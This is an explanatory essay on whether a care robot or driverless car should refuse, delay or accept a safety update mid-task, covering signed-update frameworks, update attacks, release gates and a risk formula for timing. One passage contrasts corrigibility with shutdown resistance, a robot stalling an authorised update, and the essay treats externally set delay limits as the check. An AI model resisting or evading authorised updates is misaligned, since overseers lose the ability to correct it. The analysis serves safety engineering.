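# Whether a robot should refuse, delay or accept a safety update in the middle of a task

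## What happens when an update arrives during a task

Manufacturers of robots, driverless cars and some medical devices keep changing the software after the machine leaves the factory. Part of that software may be an embodied model, a learned model whose outputs move a physical machine. When a manufacturer finds a hazard in it, it often issues a safety update, which is a new model version, rule or setting that removes or reduces the hazard. The timing of an update matters much more here than on a phone, because a machine that is driving or carrying someone can do harm if the update interrupts it or comes too late.

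Suppose a care robot is moving a patient from her bed to a wheelchair. While it is holding her in the air, the manufacturer sends an update to fix a fault that sometimes makes the robot grip too hard or too loosely. The robot could switch to the new version immediately, wait until she is in the wheelchair, or refuse the update.

The scene is invented, but engineers have already built much of it. Beijing Daily's *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026), a report from a care-robot contest in a retirement community, describes a two-armed prototype that lifted a person from a mock care bed onto a seat. In *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid called AIREC moved a 15 kg medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without human intervention. AIREC was replaying movements that a trained policy had produced in simulation, so the policy could not react to a slip, and some attempts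 failed. According to the paper, AIREC is not ready for real patients because its motors are too weak and because a typical neural network has no certificate that a small change in circumstances won't produce an unsafe action. A new version of the network would need a new certificate.

### The layers of an embodied model

Robot control usually comes in layers that run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from a maker of humanoid robots, describes three layers. A slow planner at the top interprets the scene and the spoken request and sets a goal, such as carrying the bowls to the counter. An action policy below it turns camera images, touch and joint readings into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. A motor controller at the bottom follows those targets while keeping the robot balanced, 1,000 times a second. Figure's *Helix* explains that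 the company's earlier model already separated the planner from the policy because models that understand images and language are general but slow, while policies that drive a robot's movements are fast but narrow.

In the patient lift, the planner sets the goal, "move her to the wheelchair", the action policy computes where the arms go next, and the motor controller produces the forces that keep her from falling.

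Many robots also run software that is fixed rather than trained and can overrule the layers above it. AIREC has a stability monitor that halts execution when the robot's balance point leaves the area its base supports. The survey *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes a local supervisor with a similar power to reject or interrupt actions.

An update may change any of these layers. In Helix 02 even the motor controller is a neural network, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, so a new model version can change how the robot stays upright. The faster a layer runs, the riskier it is to change mid-task. *Scheduling Dynamic Software Updates in Mobile Robots* (El Yaacoub, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the low-level loop runs late, the motors receive commands that no longer fit the robot's position, and the robot loses control. The high-level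 loop can tolerate much longer delays.

Lim and Clites (2026), in *LITHE*, froze the upper layer of a one-joint robot arm for 1.5 seconds while gravity was pulling on it hardest, and the lower layer kept holding the load using the last command it had received. The result illustrates, on a small scale, that the upper layer can pause briefly without the arm dropping its load. It is limited evidence for robots that have to keep their balance or hold a patient, because the arm was a single joint bolted in place.

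People in the room can learn very little from the description "a fix for grip force" about how dangerous the update is to apply. A release note could use the same words whether the planner was choosing a bad hold, the policy was setting the target force too high, or the motor controller was overshooting a correct target. Only a fix to the motor controller changes the loop that holds the patient up from one millisecond to the next.

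### Four messages that people confuse

A stop command halts the robot's current action without changing its software. During the lift, that would leave the patient in the air. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition the machine can stay in without unreasonable risk, such as being parked or having set down its load. A robot holding a patient is not in a safe state, because her safety still depends on the motors, the battery and the faulty grip. For a floor-cleaning robot, stopping is enough to reach a safe state, which is perhaps why people confuse the two.

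An operating restriction is an order that narrows what a machine may do without replacing its software. A city might keep driverless cars off its freeways, or a hospital might forbid its care robots to begin new lifts. A lift already under way can finish if the order allows it, but if the order doesn't cover tasks already begun, someone has to guess whether they may continue. The restriction leaves the fault in place but reduces the chances of it hurting anyone.

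An update to a rule or setting keeps the same model but changes a number or instruction, such as lowering the limit on grip force. The survey *Software reconfiguration in robotics* found that only parameter changes are in wide use, although researchers concentrate on loading and swapping whole components. A small update can still have a large effect. If the lower grip limit takes effect while the robot is lifting a patient, its arms loosen their hold.

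A rule in plain language carries the opposite danger, that the robot may receive it and keep moving as before. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026) tested two robot policies in simulation by changing their instructions partway through a task. Both policies succeeded in all ten trials when the new instruction named a different destination. When it named a different object after the robot already had a stable grasp, both failed all five trials, although they could do the same tasks when given the new instruction from the start. In a further test from one saved posture, each policy reached first for the nearer object in all 40 conditions, so it touched the right one only half the time.

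Part of the lag can come from how a policy issues its actions. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) describes policies that plan several actions at once and queue them, so the robot's first movements after a change may have been chosen before it. For changes to the physical scene, the benchmark could not show that the queue by itself mattered. For every policy, however, it found a significant difference between continuing mid-motion and first returning the robot to its starting posture with the policy reset. A robot holding a patient can't return to its starting posture. Both benchmarks changed the task or the scene and left the software alone, so applying their results to safety rules requires an inference, though a fairly direct one where the rule reaches the policy as text.

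Replacing the model is the most drastic of the four. One network hands control to another, and whatever the old one was tracking has to carry over. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025), a research agenda, lists this as an open problem because a robot's internal state may not transfer easily to a new version. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang (2026) says a replacement has to revoke the old execution's authority, then let the successor continue from whatever state is still valid. Zhang is writing about software agents, such as a coding assistant whose user changes the request halfway through. In the lift, some of the state is a person's weight on a forearm, which a program can't copy to the new network.

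A robot cannot switch to an update gradually, the way a website tries a new version on a few visitors first. Two versions cannot drive the same motor at once, as Qin, Luan and colleagues point out in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026). According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, a safety claim holds for a particular policy on a particular body under particular conditions, so an update can invalidate it even if the robot gets better at its job.

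A manufacturer could easily send several of these messages about one fault: a restriction within the hour, a cautious setting the next day and a new model weeks later. Whether the robot should accept the update depends on which message has arrived.

### Refusing, delaying and accepting

Installing an update has two steps, staging and activation. Staging means downloading and checking the update before it controls the machine. The new version takes control at activation. Staging uses storage and some computing power, but it need not disturb the lift if it stays off the processors that run the control loop. Between the two steps, engineers can add a shadow run, in which the new version runs alongside the old one without moving anything. If the update causes problems after activation, they can return to the previous version, which is called a rollback.

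Refusing an update means never activating it, delaying means activating it later, at a stated time or on a stated condition, and accepting means activating it immediately. These definitions depend on when the new version takes control, which can obscure the fact that it will take control whether the robot accepts or delays. For example, a robot might stage a fix while lifting a patient, set the patient down in the wheelchair, park, and then activate the fix. It would be a mistake to call this a refusal, or even reluctance, because the robot has accepted the update and delayed only its activation.

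Some industrial robots already work this way. *Robot software maintenance*, a help page from the robot company Hirebotics, gives a default maintenance window of two hours early on Sunday and states that the robot will not reboot while a program is running. The arm powers off when maintenance begins. That is sensible for an idle arm in a workshop but dangerous for one holding a patient, so the care robot would also need to wait until it is no longer holding her.

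The customer can also reschedule the Hirebotics window at any time. This shows a general weakness of allowing delay, because an operator who postpones the update every Sunday has in effect refused it. A delay limit prevents this by setting the longest an update may wait before the machine must go to a safe state and activate it. For example, the care robot might lower the patient back onto the bed if the transfer to the wheelchair takes too long.

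Conditions for waiting can differ from step to step. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026), a system for household robots, labels each step of a task as interruptible immediately, interruptible only at the next safe point, or uninterruptible until it finishes. The labels were designed for new chores that arrive during old ones, but they would also work for software updates. The robot could be interrupted immediately while reaching towards the bed, but not while turning with the patient lifted. However, an "uninterruptible" label sets no time limit. If the wheelchair has rolled out of reach, the step may never finish, and the update would be delayed for as long as the step continues.

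Qin and colleagues use a longer list of responses for robot skills. A candidate version may be rejected, tested in isolation, run in shadow, activated under monitoring, or activated tentatively with a rollback ready. Rejection matches refusal only if it is final, since a candidate that fails today may pass after repair. Isolated testing and shadow running both happen before activation, when the candidate has not yet been refused.

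### Who might decide

Several parties have some claim to decide when the update is installed. The authorised updater is the person or body entitled to change the machine's software, here the manufacturer. It knows the most about the fault but may not know that the robot is holding a patient in the air. The operator, such as a nurse in the room, can see the patient and whether the bed is still within reach, but probably can't judge a change to a neural network. The patient has the most at stake and may be the first to feel a problem with the grip, but she may be frightened, sedated or unable to speak.

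Fixed software on the machine can apply a rule such as "no activation while the arms carry a load" within milliseconds, but it will apply the rule just as strictly in cases its programmers didn't anticipate. The model has the most detailed current information about the lift, and could in principle detect that the next two seconds are a bad time to activate the update and the ten after that are fine. But the update is meant to correct the model, and a fault that distorts its sense of grip may also distort its estimate of whether the grip is safe enough to continue.

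Leaving the choice with the model also raises the question of corrigibility, the disposition to let authorised people correct, retrain, pause or shut down the system. The opposite failure is shutdown resistance, which means acting to prevent or evade an authorised stop. For a few seconds, a robot that finishes setting a patient down would look the same as one that is stalling. A stated condition for the delay and a limit on its length, both set by someone other than the model, would let an observer tell them apart.

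Whoever decides must weigh the same two risks. The longer the lift continues on the old version, the more likely its known fault is to appear, but changing versions mid-lift may itself cause the fall that the update was meant to prevent. Both risks end once the patient is sitting in the wheelchair, which is a strong reason to wait if the lift is nearly finished and the fault is rare. That reason is weaker if the robot's grip is already slipping, because the robot may not get the patient to the wheelchair on the old version. The choice is then between a failing controller and one that may never have been tested taking over while the robot is holding a person.

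## Checking that an update is genuine and better than what it replaces

The choice in a failing lift would be easier if someone had already tested the new controller, and most of that work can happen long before the lift begins. Someone has to confirm that the update came from the authorised updater and that it is better than the version it would replace. The origin check has to come first, because a robot that test-runs a forged package has already run the attacker's code.

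### How a robot can tell who sent an update

A digital signature lets the robot check who issued a file. The manufacturer signs with a private key it keeps secret, and every robot carries the matching public key, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one. In practice the manufacturer signs a short description of the update, giving the file's size and its hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file.

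A single key is a weak defence, since whoever steals it can sign anything. The Update Framework, an open specification that grew out of security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, divides the work among four roles with separate keys:

- The root role lists the keys that the robot should trust for the other roles.
- The targets role signs the hashes and sizes of the files.
- The snapshot role signs the current version numbers of those descriptions, so that nobody can combine pieces of different releases.
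- The timestamp role signs a frequently renewed statement of which snapshot is the newest.

A role can also require several signatures, say from three of five key holders.

The manufacturer can protect some of these keys better than others. An automated process has to keep signing timestamps, so the timestamp key sits on a connected server where an intruder may reach it. The root keys are rarely needed and can stay offline, for example in a safe. The specification forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately rely on for the files they install. Someone who stole only the timestamp key might hide a new release for a while, but couldn't make the robot accept a forged one.

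The robot would check the grip fix in roughly these steps. It fetches the latest timestamp and confirms that it is correctly signed, has not expired and is no older than the last one received. The timestamp contains the hash of the snapshot, which the robot downloads and checks in the same way. The snapshot contains the version number of the targets file, which contains the hash and size of the new model. The robot then downloads the model and compares it with the signed hash, and the rest of its software can't open the file until they match.

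Cars need a more elaborate system, because one vehicle contains many small computers and two similar vehicles may need different software. Uptane, the framework's version for ground vehicles, uses two repositories. The Image repository holds all the available software, with descriptions signed by offline keys. The Director repository records what each vehicle has installed and uses online keys to sign instructions for individual vehicles. Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), a slide presentation, explains that earlier systems made manufacturers choose between tailoring updates on demand and surviving a break-in. For example, a manufacturer that relied on offline keys alone couldn't instantly blacklist a buggy update.

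Under Uptane, the vehicle's main computer installs a file only if the Director and Image repositories agree about it. An intruder who controls only the Director can choose among genuine files but can't add new ones. The Uptane standard mentions medical devices as another possible use. Nothing in the design is specific to vehicles, so it would probably also suit a care robot with several computers, though this is an inference.

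### Old versions and missing ones

An old model still has a valid signature, so an attacker can record its release and send it again to return the robot to a version with a known fault. Security engineers call this a rollback attack. Version numbers prevent it, because the robot refuses anything older than the newest version it has received. But this also blocks a legitimate rollback that the manufacturer orders, so the robot needs some way to distinguish the two, such as a freshly signed instruction that names the older model.

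A mix-and-match attack uses parts that are all genuine but don't work together. An attacker could also let most of a signed bundle through and block one part. Either attack could be dangerous in a robot with several layers of control. If the new action policy arrives without the motor controller it was trained with, the old controller may receive arm targets it can't follow.

An attacker who can't forge an update may still withhold one. The simplest way is to block the traffic. A slow retrieval attack lets through just enough data to avoid a timeout, so both ends of the connection seem to be working. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the robot the same properly signed release, so the robot finds nothing new to install.

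Expiry dates help a robot detect a freeze, in which an attacker keeps sending it old metadata to hide newer updates. According to The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*, every signed metadata file has an expiry date, so the robot rejects an old file even if its signature is still valid. The manufacturer therefore has to keep signing new metadata, even in months when it releases no updates. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls these regular signatures “by far the most controversial part” of the framework because they address a fairly narrow threat. Expiry checks also depend on the robot's clock. An attacker who can set the clock back can make an expired file look current, which is why Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* requires a vehicle computer to receive a fairly recent time as soon as it powers on.

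The threat looks broader for a machine that can injure people. The Uptane standard lists, among other attacker goals, stopping vehicles from fixing software problems and comparing two releases to find out which vulnerability the newer one fixed. An attacker who does both knows about a fault that some robots still have, and any delay in updating them gives the attacker more time to exploit it.

Any rule that lets a robot delay an update may also let an attacker delay it. Suppose a care robot postpones activation whenever its arms carry a load. Someone who can falsify the load reading can postpone the fix indefinitely without altering the update or its signature. A time limit on the delay prevents this, provided the attacker can't tamper with the clock.

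Someone who controls the connection can always block an update, however it is signed. The Update Framework ensures only that the client will detect the problem, and its specification leaves the response to whoever builds the update system. A care robot that stops receiving fresh timestamps should presumably finish any lift in progress, tell the staff and, if none arrive for a set period, start no more lifts. That period is difficult to choose, because if it is too short, a broken router could take every robot in the hospital out of service.

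### When refusal is plainly right

A robot should refuse a package that has an invalid signature, too few signatures, a hash that doesn't match or a version number lower than one already seen. It should also refuse one if the description has expired or the two repositories disagree. The urgency of the accompanying message makes no difference. Fixed software can apply these rules without using the model. Refusing a forgery is compatible with corrigibility because the authorised updater never sent it. But the robot should keep looking for the genuine fix, because the bad package may be a real update that someone corrupted in transit.

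An attacker who steals enough root keys can issue updates that pass every check. The Update Framework advises assuming that the attacker has already taken over the affected machines, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible. Some AI developers' documents discuss how a model should behave when its chain of authority is compromised, but the model cannot tell from a signature check that this has happened.

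A valid signature is also no evidence of an update's quality. The Uptane standard excludes malware inside a trusted package from its scope, and a signature check doesn't catch honest mistakes either. For example, an official update cut the power to some Jeeps on the road.

### Why a retrained policy needs trials

With ordinary code, a reviewer can compare the old and new versions line by line and run unit tests, which feed in a fixed input and check for the correct output. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a retrained skill has no changelog and that unit tests can't settle whether it still works. The skill's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next and shifts with every round of training. The practical alternative is to run the old and new versions many times and compare the results.

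The number of trials depends on how rare a failure the manufacturer needs to rule out. If a new version fails in a fraction *p* of lifts, the chance that *n* independent lifts all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Thirty perfect lifts therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 10%. Ruling out one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000 perfect lifts. A grip fault that occurs once in a thousand lifts has about a 97% chance of not appearing in thirty trials. To find out whether the fix works, the manufacturer would have to recreate the conditions that trigger the fault, such as a wet sleeve or an unusual shift in weight.

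Training results also vary by chance. On a simulated task in which two arms put a peg in a hole, the team trained the same method three times with the same settings. The best success rates in the three runs were 23.3%, 70.0% and 73.3%. A single good score is therefore weak evidence that a new version is better.

### Four checks, a sandbox and a shadow run

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin and colleagues propose checking every new version of a robot skill in four ways before it can control anything. The interface check tests whether the planner and the rest of the software can still call the skill correctly. The policy check tests whether the robot's existing rules cover everything the new version might do. The behavioural check compares the old and new versions' records of success, timing, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries. The recovery check tests whether the robot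 could still interrupt the new version and go back to the old one.

In one of the paper's examples, an upgraded grasping skill succeeds more often, but it squeezes 40% harder and skips a step that aligned the gripper beforehand. Every grasp stays below the hard force limit, so a monitor that looks at one action at a time detects nothing wrong. The behavioural check would detect a rise in anomalies from 5% to 18%, and the recovery check would show that the rollback procedure had relied on the missing alignment step. The figures are illustrative, but the example shows why a force limit on the running robot can't replace a comparison between versions.

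A candidate update that passes the earlier checks goes into a sandbox, where it performs standard tasks under disturbances such as sensor noise and delays. It then does a shadow run on the same inputs that the active version receives. The conditions for activating it depend on the setting and may include human approval if people share the workspace. After activation, the system continues to monitor the update and is ready to roll it back.

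The team tested this on a simulated arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects, using both sound and deliberately faulty upgrades. They ran six rounds with 15 random seeds. When each new version immediately replaced the old one, the share of activations that led to unsafe behaviour reached 60% in the final round. The spread around that average suggests that nine of the 15 runs ended with an unsafe version in control. With the checks in place, no activations were unsafe in any round (p = 0.003 for the difference).

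Final task success was 67.4% with the checks, compared with 72.9% with direct replacement and 65.5% for a robot that never updated. On these averages, the checks kept about 2 points of a gain of about 7, although according to the paper they preserve most of the benefit of upgrading. The gap between 72.9% and 67.4% could also be chance (p = 0.094), and the result on usefulness is much less clear than the result on safety.

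In a separate screening test with planted faults, the four checks stopped 18 of 24 faulty updates and let all 18 sound ones through. The six faulty updates that got through were borderline cases, and later stages caught them. Loosening the thresholds by 10% cut the share of faults stopped at screening from 75% to 37.5%. The researchers built the faults to violate the same four kinds of compatibility that the checks look for, so the test gives little idea of how the checks would handle faults nobody had anticipated.

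The shadow run found problems that the sandbox had missed, and accounted for 40% of all regressions detected before activation. For instance, some candidates kept retrying a movement, which appeared only under live timing, though the live conditions were also simulated. A shadow run is limited because the old version still controls the robot's movements. If the new version would have let the patient's arm slip, the shadow run may record a weaker grip command, but the arm never slips, so the run can't show how the new version would have recovered.

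Rollback worked in 79.8% of the cases where an activated version had problems (79.6% in the paper's detailed results). About one attempt in five failed, even though the tests ran in a simulator that can restore an earlier state instantly. A real arm first has to reach a safe posture while still touching whatever it was handling. The possibility of rollback is therefore a poor reason to activate an update early on a robot that is holding a patient.

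### What a release gate catches and what it costs

The companion study of skill modules, also in simulation, tried a simpler check on the peg-in-hole task. A release gate ran the old and new versions for 30 fresh episodes each, and accepted the new version only if its average reward, a running score for progress on the task, was no more than 10% lower than the old one's. Qin and colleagues sabotaged 12 new versions by adding enough random noise to their networks to do clear damage. The gate rejected all 12, but this result was close to guaranteed because each had lost between 16% and 36% of its reward.

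The gate also rejected 22.5% of the candidates that nobody had sabotaged. The rate was 0% in two of the four runs, and 40% and 50% in the other two. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can make a policy worse, but the researchers had no independent record of which candidates were sound.

Wrongly rejecting a routine improvement wastes some time, but wrongly rejecting a safety update leaves a known hazard in place. A gate like this one might be biased against safety updates, because a fix that makes the robot grip more cautiously could lower its average reward by more than 10% while removing a rare crushing injury. The manufacturer would need to measure the hazard separately and decide beforehand how much performance it is willing to lose.

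The researchers also tested the opposite policy: activate every update, and restore the old version if reward fell more than 15% below its recent level. This detector caught nine of the 12 sabotaged versions and raised no false alarms. It missed three, all in the same run, because the drops it measured were only 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%. Even when the detector worked, the sabotaged version had already controlled the robot, which is tolerable when the task is putting a peg in a hole but not when it is lifting a patient.

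Measuring only the hazard can also mislead, as it did when the same team tested a safety filter. The filter inspected each action and changed or blocked the unsafe ones. On five single-arm tasks it removed 98% to 100% of violations, largely by replacing the robot's whole command with zeros on 98% to 100% of steps, because someone had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace. No task succeeded with the filter on. Five of the six test tasks had no successes without it either, mostly because they used untrained policies, so the direct evidence of lost work is a fall from 2% to 0% on the two-armed task. Still, a filter that stops a robot from moving would score almost perfectly on a test that counts only violations, and a care robot that passed such a test could leave a patient hanging in the air.

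### A trial on a real robot

In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policy updates on a physical robot arm. Their system, ROBO-COP, has a planner that chooses between a learned policy and scripted movements. The system collects successful movements from its own work, retrains the policy on them when this seems likely to help, and puts the retrained policy through a trial period.

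On the physical robot, probation lasted for up to ten attempts at the task. The planner tried the new policy first and could fall back on the old one if it failed. To be adopted, the new policy had to keep overall success within 10 percentage points of the old level, avoid a similar drop in skills that earlier updates had improved, and pass a language model's check that it had actually performed the skills it was trained for. This check was included because the old policy could finish a task that the new one had failed, which would make the overall score misleading.

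| Task | What happened to the update | Success with the old policy | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidded pot | Passed probation and went into use | 35% | 70% |
| Cup and tape | Failed probation, old policy stayed | 40% | 40% |
| Mustard and carrots | Researchers forced training and skipped verification | 40% | 20% |

The verified update doubled success on the lidded pot and the unverified one halved it on mustard and carrots, but each figure comes from 20 tests. If the old and new policies were equally good, a gap as large as the first would appear about 6% of the time, and a gap as large as the second about 30% of the time. The tasks also differed, and ROBO-COP had ruled out training on mustard and carrots, so the poor result there may reflect bad training data as much as missing verification.

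The simulated part of the study is larger and had similar results. Across ten tasks, average success was 64.8% with an unchanged policy, 65.8% when the system retrained on a fixed schedule and activated every update, and 73.8% with ROBO-COP, which rejected five of its 12 candidates. ROBO-COP also chose when to train, so the improvement can't be attributed to verification alone. An update could also pass verification and still do worse than the old policy. On a task of taking bananas out of a bin, Zhang and colleagues found that the system with an adopted update succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the system that had kept its old policy.

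During probation, unlike in a shadow run, the new policy controls the arm. This provides evidence that a shadow run can't, including how the policy copes with its own mistakes, but those mistakes have real consequences. Dropping a cup does little harm, but a manufacturer of care robots would have to run such trials with a weighted mannequin, or on a test robot in its own laboratory, before the update reached any robot holding a patient.

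### What is left for the running model to judge

Nearly all of these checks can finish before activation. The robot can verify signatures and version numbers during a lift, and the manufacturer can run the simulated and physical trials before release. A shadow run can last for days of ordinary work if the robot has spare computing power. In the simulated arm study, the checks, sandbox and shadow run together took 2 to 5 seconds per candidate. The robot could therefore have a genuine, tested version in storage before it picks up its next patient.

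Fixed software can do the remaining checks, confirming that no newer version has replaced the staged update, that the old version is still available for a rollback, and that the robot's arms are empty. The running model has no special information about the new network, so its prediction of whether the update is an improvement would be a guess.

Urgent fixes are the main exception, because the manufacturer may want to send one before it has finished testing. It can often avoid this by first sending a restriction that stops robots from starting new lifts while the trials continue. The restriction doesn't help a robot that is already holding someone when its grip starts to fail, but having the running model assess the untested fix would not make up for the missing trials.

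## Choosing the moment to activate an update

A robot with a tested update in storage needs a rule for when to activate it. Many robots and vehicles are not safe when they stop, so they cannot use the simplest rule, which is to stop the machine, switch versions and start again.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

A humanoid robot stays upright because its motors keep correcting its balance, so if it loses power it can fall on someone. A report on future humanoid standards from the engineering association IEEE (2025) explains that braking every joint and turning off the power is a conventional safe state for a robot arm fixed to the floor. It may not be safe for a humanoid, which can topple in a locked pose. An arm can also drop its load if its gripper needs power to stay closed. If a car stops in a live traffic lane, another car may run into it.

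The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 divides machine stops into three categories, according to what happens to the motors' power. Under the definitions from Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial equipment, they would have these effects on the patient lift:

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Effect on the patient lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off immediately | The arms drop or lock on their brakes, depending on their design |
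| 1 | Stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The arms stop smoothly, then rely on their brakes to hold her |
| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | The arms stop and keep holding her under power |

A category 2 stop, which leaves the motors powered, looks best when a robot is holding a patient in mid-air. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a reference page from a sensor maker, rules out category 2 for emergencies and reserves it for changes of operating mode. An update is usually more like a change of mode than an emergency, so a category 2 stop may be appropriate. It would suit an update to the planner but not to the motor controller, because powered motors still need software to set their forces.

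A category 1 stop would suit the care robot if the robot set the patient down before its power went off. In wenglor's description, the power goes off once the machine is in a safe state, but Schneider Electric's requires only that the machine has stopped moving, which could allow the power to go off while the robot is still holding a patient.

### What robot standards require

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, added a requirement for a normal stop function, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. A normal stop is the natural choice for an update, unless the fault being fixed is already putting someone in danger. Under a related technical report, ISO/TR 20218-1, a robot should not drop its load when it loses power. IEEE notes that this may be easy for an arm on a fixed base, but a humanoid that loses power may fall over with the load.

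Under ISO 13482, designers of personal care robots are to minimise overturning and falling caused by failures or foreseeable misuse. Under IEC 63310, which covers robots that help people live independently, robots that help people move, other than wearable or wheeled ones, should be able to finish their intended tasks. A robot that stopped halfway through transferring a person to install new software would presumably fall short of the IEC standard.

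Most safety standards also require that stopping a robot not create new hazards. IEEE notes that this is hard for a moving humanoid, which may have to take a step or swing an arm to come to rest. Either movement could hit someone nearby.

ISO has a committee draft (ISO/CD 25785-1) for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Work on it began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an article by Novanta, a company taking part in the work. The draft excludes robots outside industrial workplaces, such as medical robots, and refers readers to ISO 13482 and other standards for those. But IEEE found that ISO 13482 does not address robots that balance themselves, so neither standard would cover the balancing of a humanoid that lifts patients.

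A humanoid may also be able to stop safely at one moment and not at the next. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) notes that humanoids typically respond to an emergency stop with a fixed manoeuvre, without checking whether they can stop safely from their current state. The proposed system estimates whether a trained stopping policy would succeed and, if not, switches to a policy that damps the robot's movement. A similar estimate could help in choosing when to activate an update, because the risk of changing controllers probably also depends on the robot's posture and speed. The system deals only with stopping, so this is an inference. Its estimators are learned, so the manufacturer would have to test them as carefully as the stopping policy.

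### The minimal risk condition of a driverless car

Engineers call an automated vehicle's safe state the minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. To reach it, the vehicle must stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² unless it has a severe failure. From 100 km/h, braking at that rate takes about seven seconds and 96 metres. The vehicle may leave the condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone.

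The right place to stop depends on the vehicle and the problem. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt immediately.

It is less clear whether stopping in a live lane should count. Bryant Walker Smith discusses three cases in a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022). In the first two, the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks the road, and stopping in the lane is the best any driving system could do. In the third, a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, so it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best this system can do, but a working one would have reached the shoulder. The post proposes calling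 the best condition the damaged system can reach "attainable" and the one a working system would reach "expected". Under this proposal, a system that reaches only the attainable condition has still failed.

The same distinction would be useful for robots. If a care robot with a failing grip can only freeze while holding the patient in the air, freezing may be its best option, but its manufacturer shouldn't be able to call that a safe state. The expected state is the patient resting on a bed or chair.

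A draft UN regulation on automated driving uses the term "mitigated risk condition". It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which the vehicle could end up anywhere from its own lane to the nearest parking spot. SAE pointed out in *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) that the text then under discussion did not require a report when a vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe place.

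Waiting for a minimal risk condition would therefore be a poor rule for activating an update, because it could leave a car installing software in a traffic lane. Waiting until the car is parked is safer. EU law already takes a similar approach to changes of control. Vehicles with both manual and automated modes may switch between them only at a standstill. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) normally allows an automated parking feature to turn on or off only in a parking space or a designated handover area. These rules concern who or what is driving, and a separate UN regulation covers vehicle software updates.

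Moving to a safer place can also cause harm, so any plan that sends a machine to a safe state has to account for the risk of getting there. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped briefly, then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

### A formula for when to switch

A simple model brings these risks together. Suppose an update arrives with time *T* left in a task, and the robot activates it after waiting for time *t*. The model needs three quantities:

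- *a* is the old version's rate of harm, for example in injuries per second.
- *b* is the new version's rate of harm.
- *s*(*t*) is the risk that switching at time *t* will itself injure someone.

The robot runs the old version for time *t*, switches, and runs the new version for the rest of the task. The total expected harm is

*a*·*t* + *s*(*t*) + *b*·(*T* − *t*)

and the best moment to switch is the *t* that makes this smallest. Switching immediately gives *s*(0) + *b*·*T*. Waiting until *t* is better only if

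*s*(0) − *s*(*t*) > (*a* − *b*)·*t*

The left side is how much safer the switch becomes, and the right side is the extra harm from running the old version in the meantime. Waiting another second is worthwhile if the switching risk is falling by more than *a* − *b* per second. The robot also has to look ahead, because the risk may rise before it falls, as when a care robot lifts a patient and later sets her down.

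The model assumes that all injuries are equally serious, that the risks are small enough to add together, and that *a* and *b* stay constant. It also requires knowing *s*(*t*), which a manufacturer could estimate by switching versions at many points in a lift while the robot held a weighted mannequin. If the new version is worse than the old one, *a* − *b* is negative, and waiting is safer according to the formula even when the switch gets no safer. The manufacturer therefore has to test the update before anyone uses the formula to time it.

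### The patient lift in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a lift takes 50 seconds and the update arrives halfway through, so *T* is 25 seconds. The grip fault appears in one lift in a thousand, and one in a hundred of those faults injures the patient. That makes 10 injuries per million lifts, so *a* is 0.2 per million for each second of lifting. The new version is ten times safer, so *b* is 0.02 per million.

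Nobody has tested switching to the new version while the robot's arms hold a person, and the manufacturer estimates a 5% risk of injury from doing so, or 50,000 per million. Once the patient is in the wheelchair, the switching risk falls to 1 per million. The robot should finish the transfer before it switches, because waiting 25 seconds removes 49,999 per million of switching risk and adds only (0.2 − 0.02) × 25 = 4.5 per million of extra risk from running the old version.

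Now suppose the patient's sleeve is already slipping through the gripper, and *a* has risen to 4,000 per million per second. Waiting 25 seconds would add a risk of about 100,000 per million, twice the risk it avoids. The robot could switch immediately or lower her back onto the bed first. Lowering her takes 5 seconds, and reversing the lift adds a risk of 100 per million.

| Choice | Injuries per million lifts, rare fault | Injuries per million lifts, grip already slipping |
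|---|---|---|
| Switch immediately | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Lower her onto the bed, then switch | about 102 | about 20,100 |
| Finish the transfer, then switch | 6 | about 100,000 |

If the grip is slipping, a controlled set-down is the safest option. An immediate switch would be safer if, long before the lift, the manufacturer had tested the handover under load and cut its risk to 5,000 per million. If the bed is out of reach, the only options are switching and finishing, and finishing is safer as long as *a* stays below about 2,000 per million per second.

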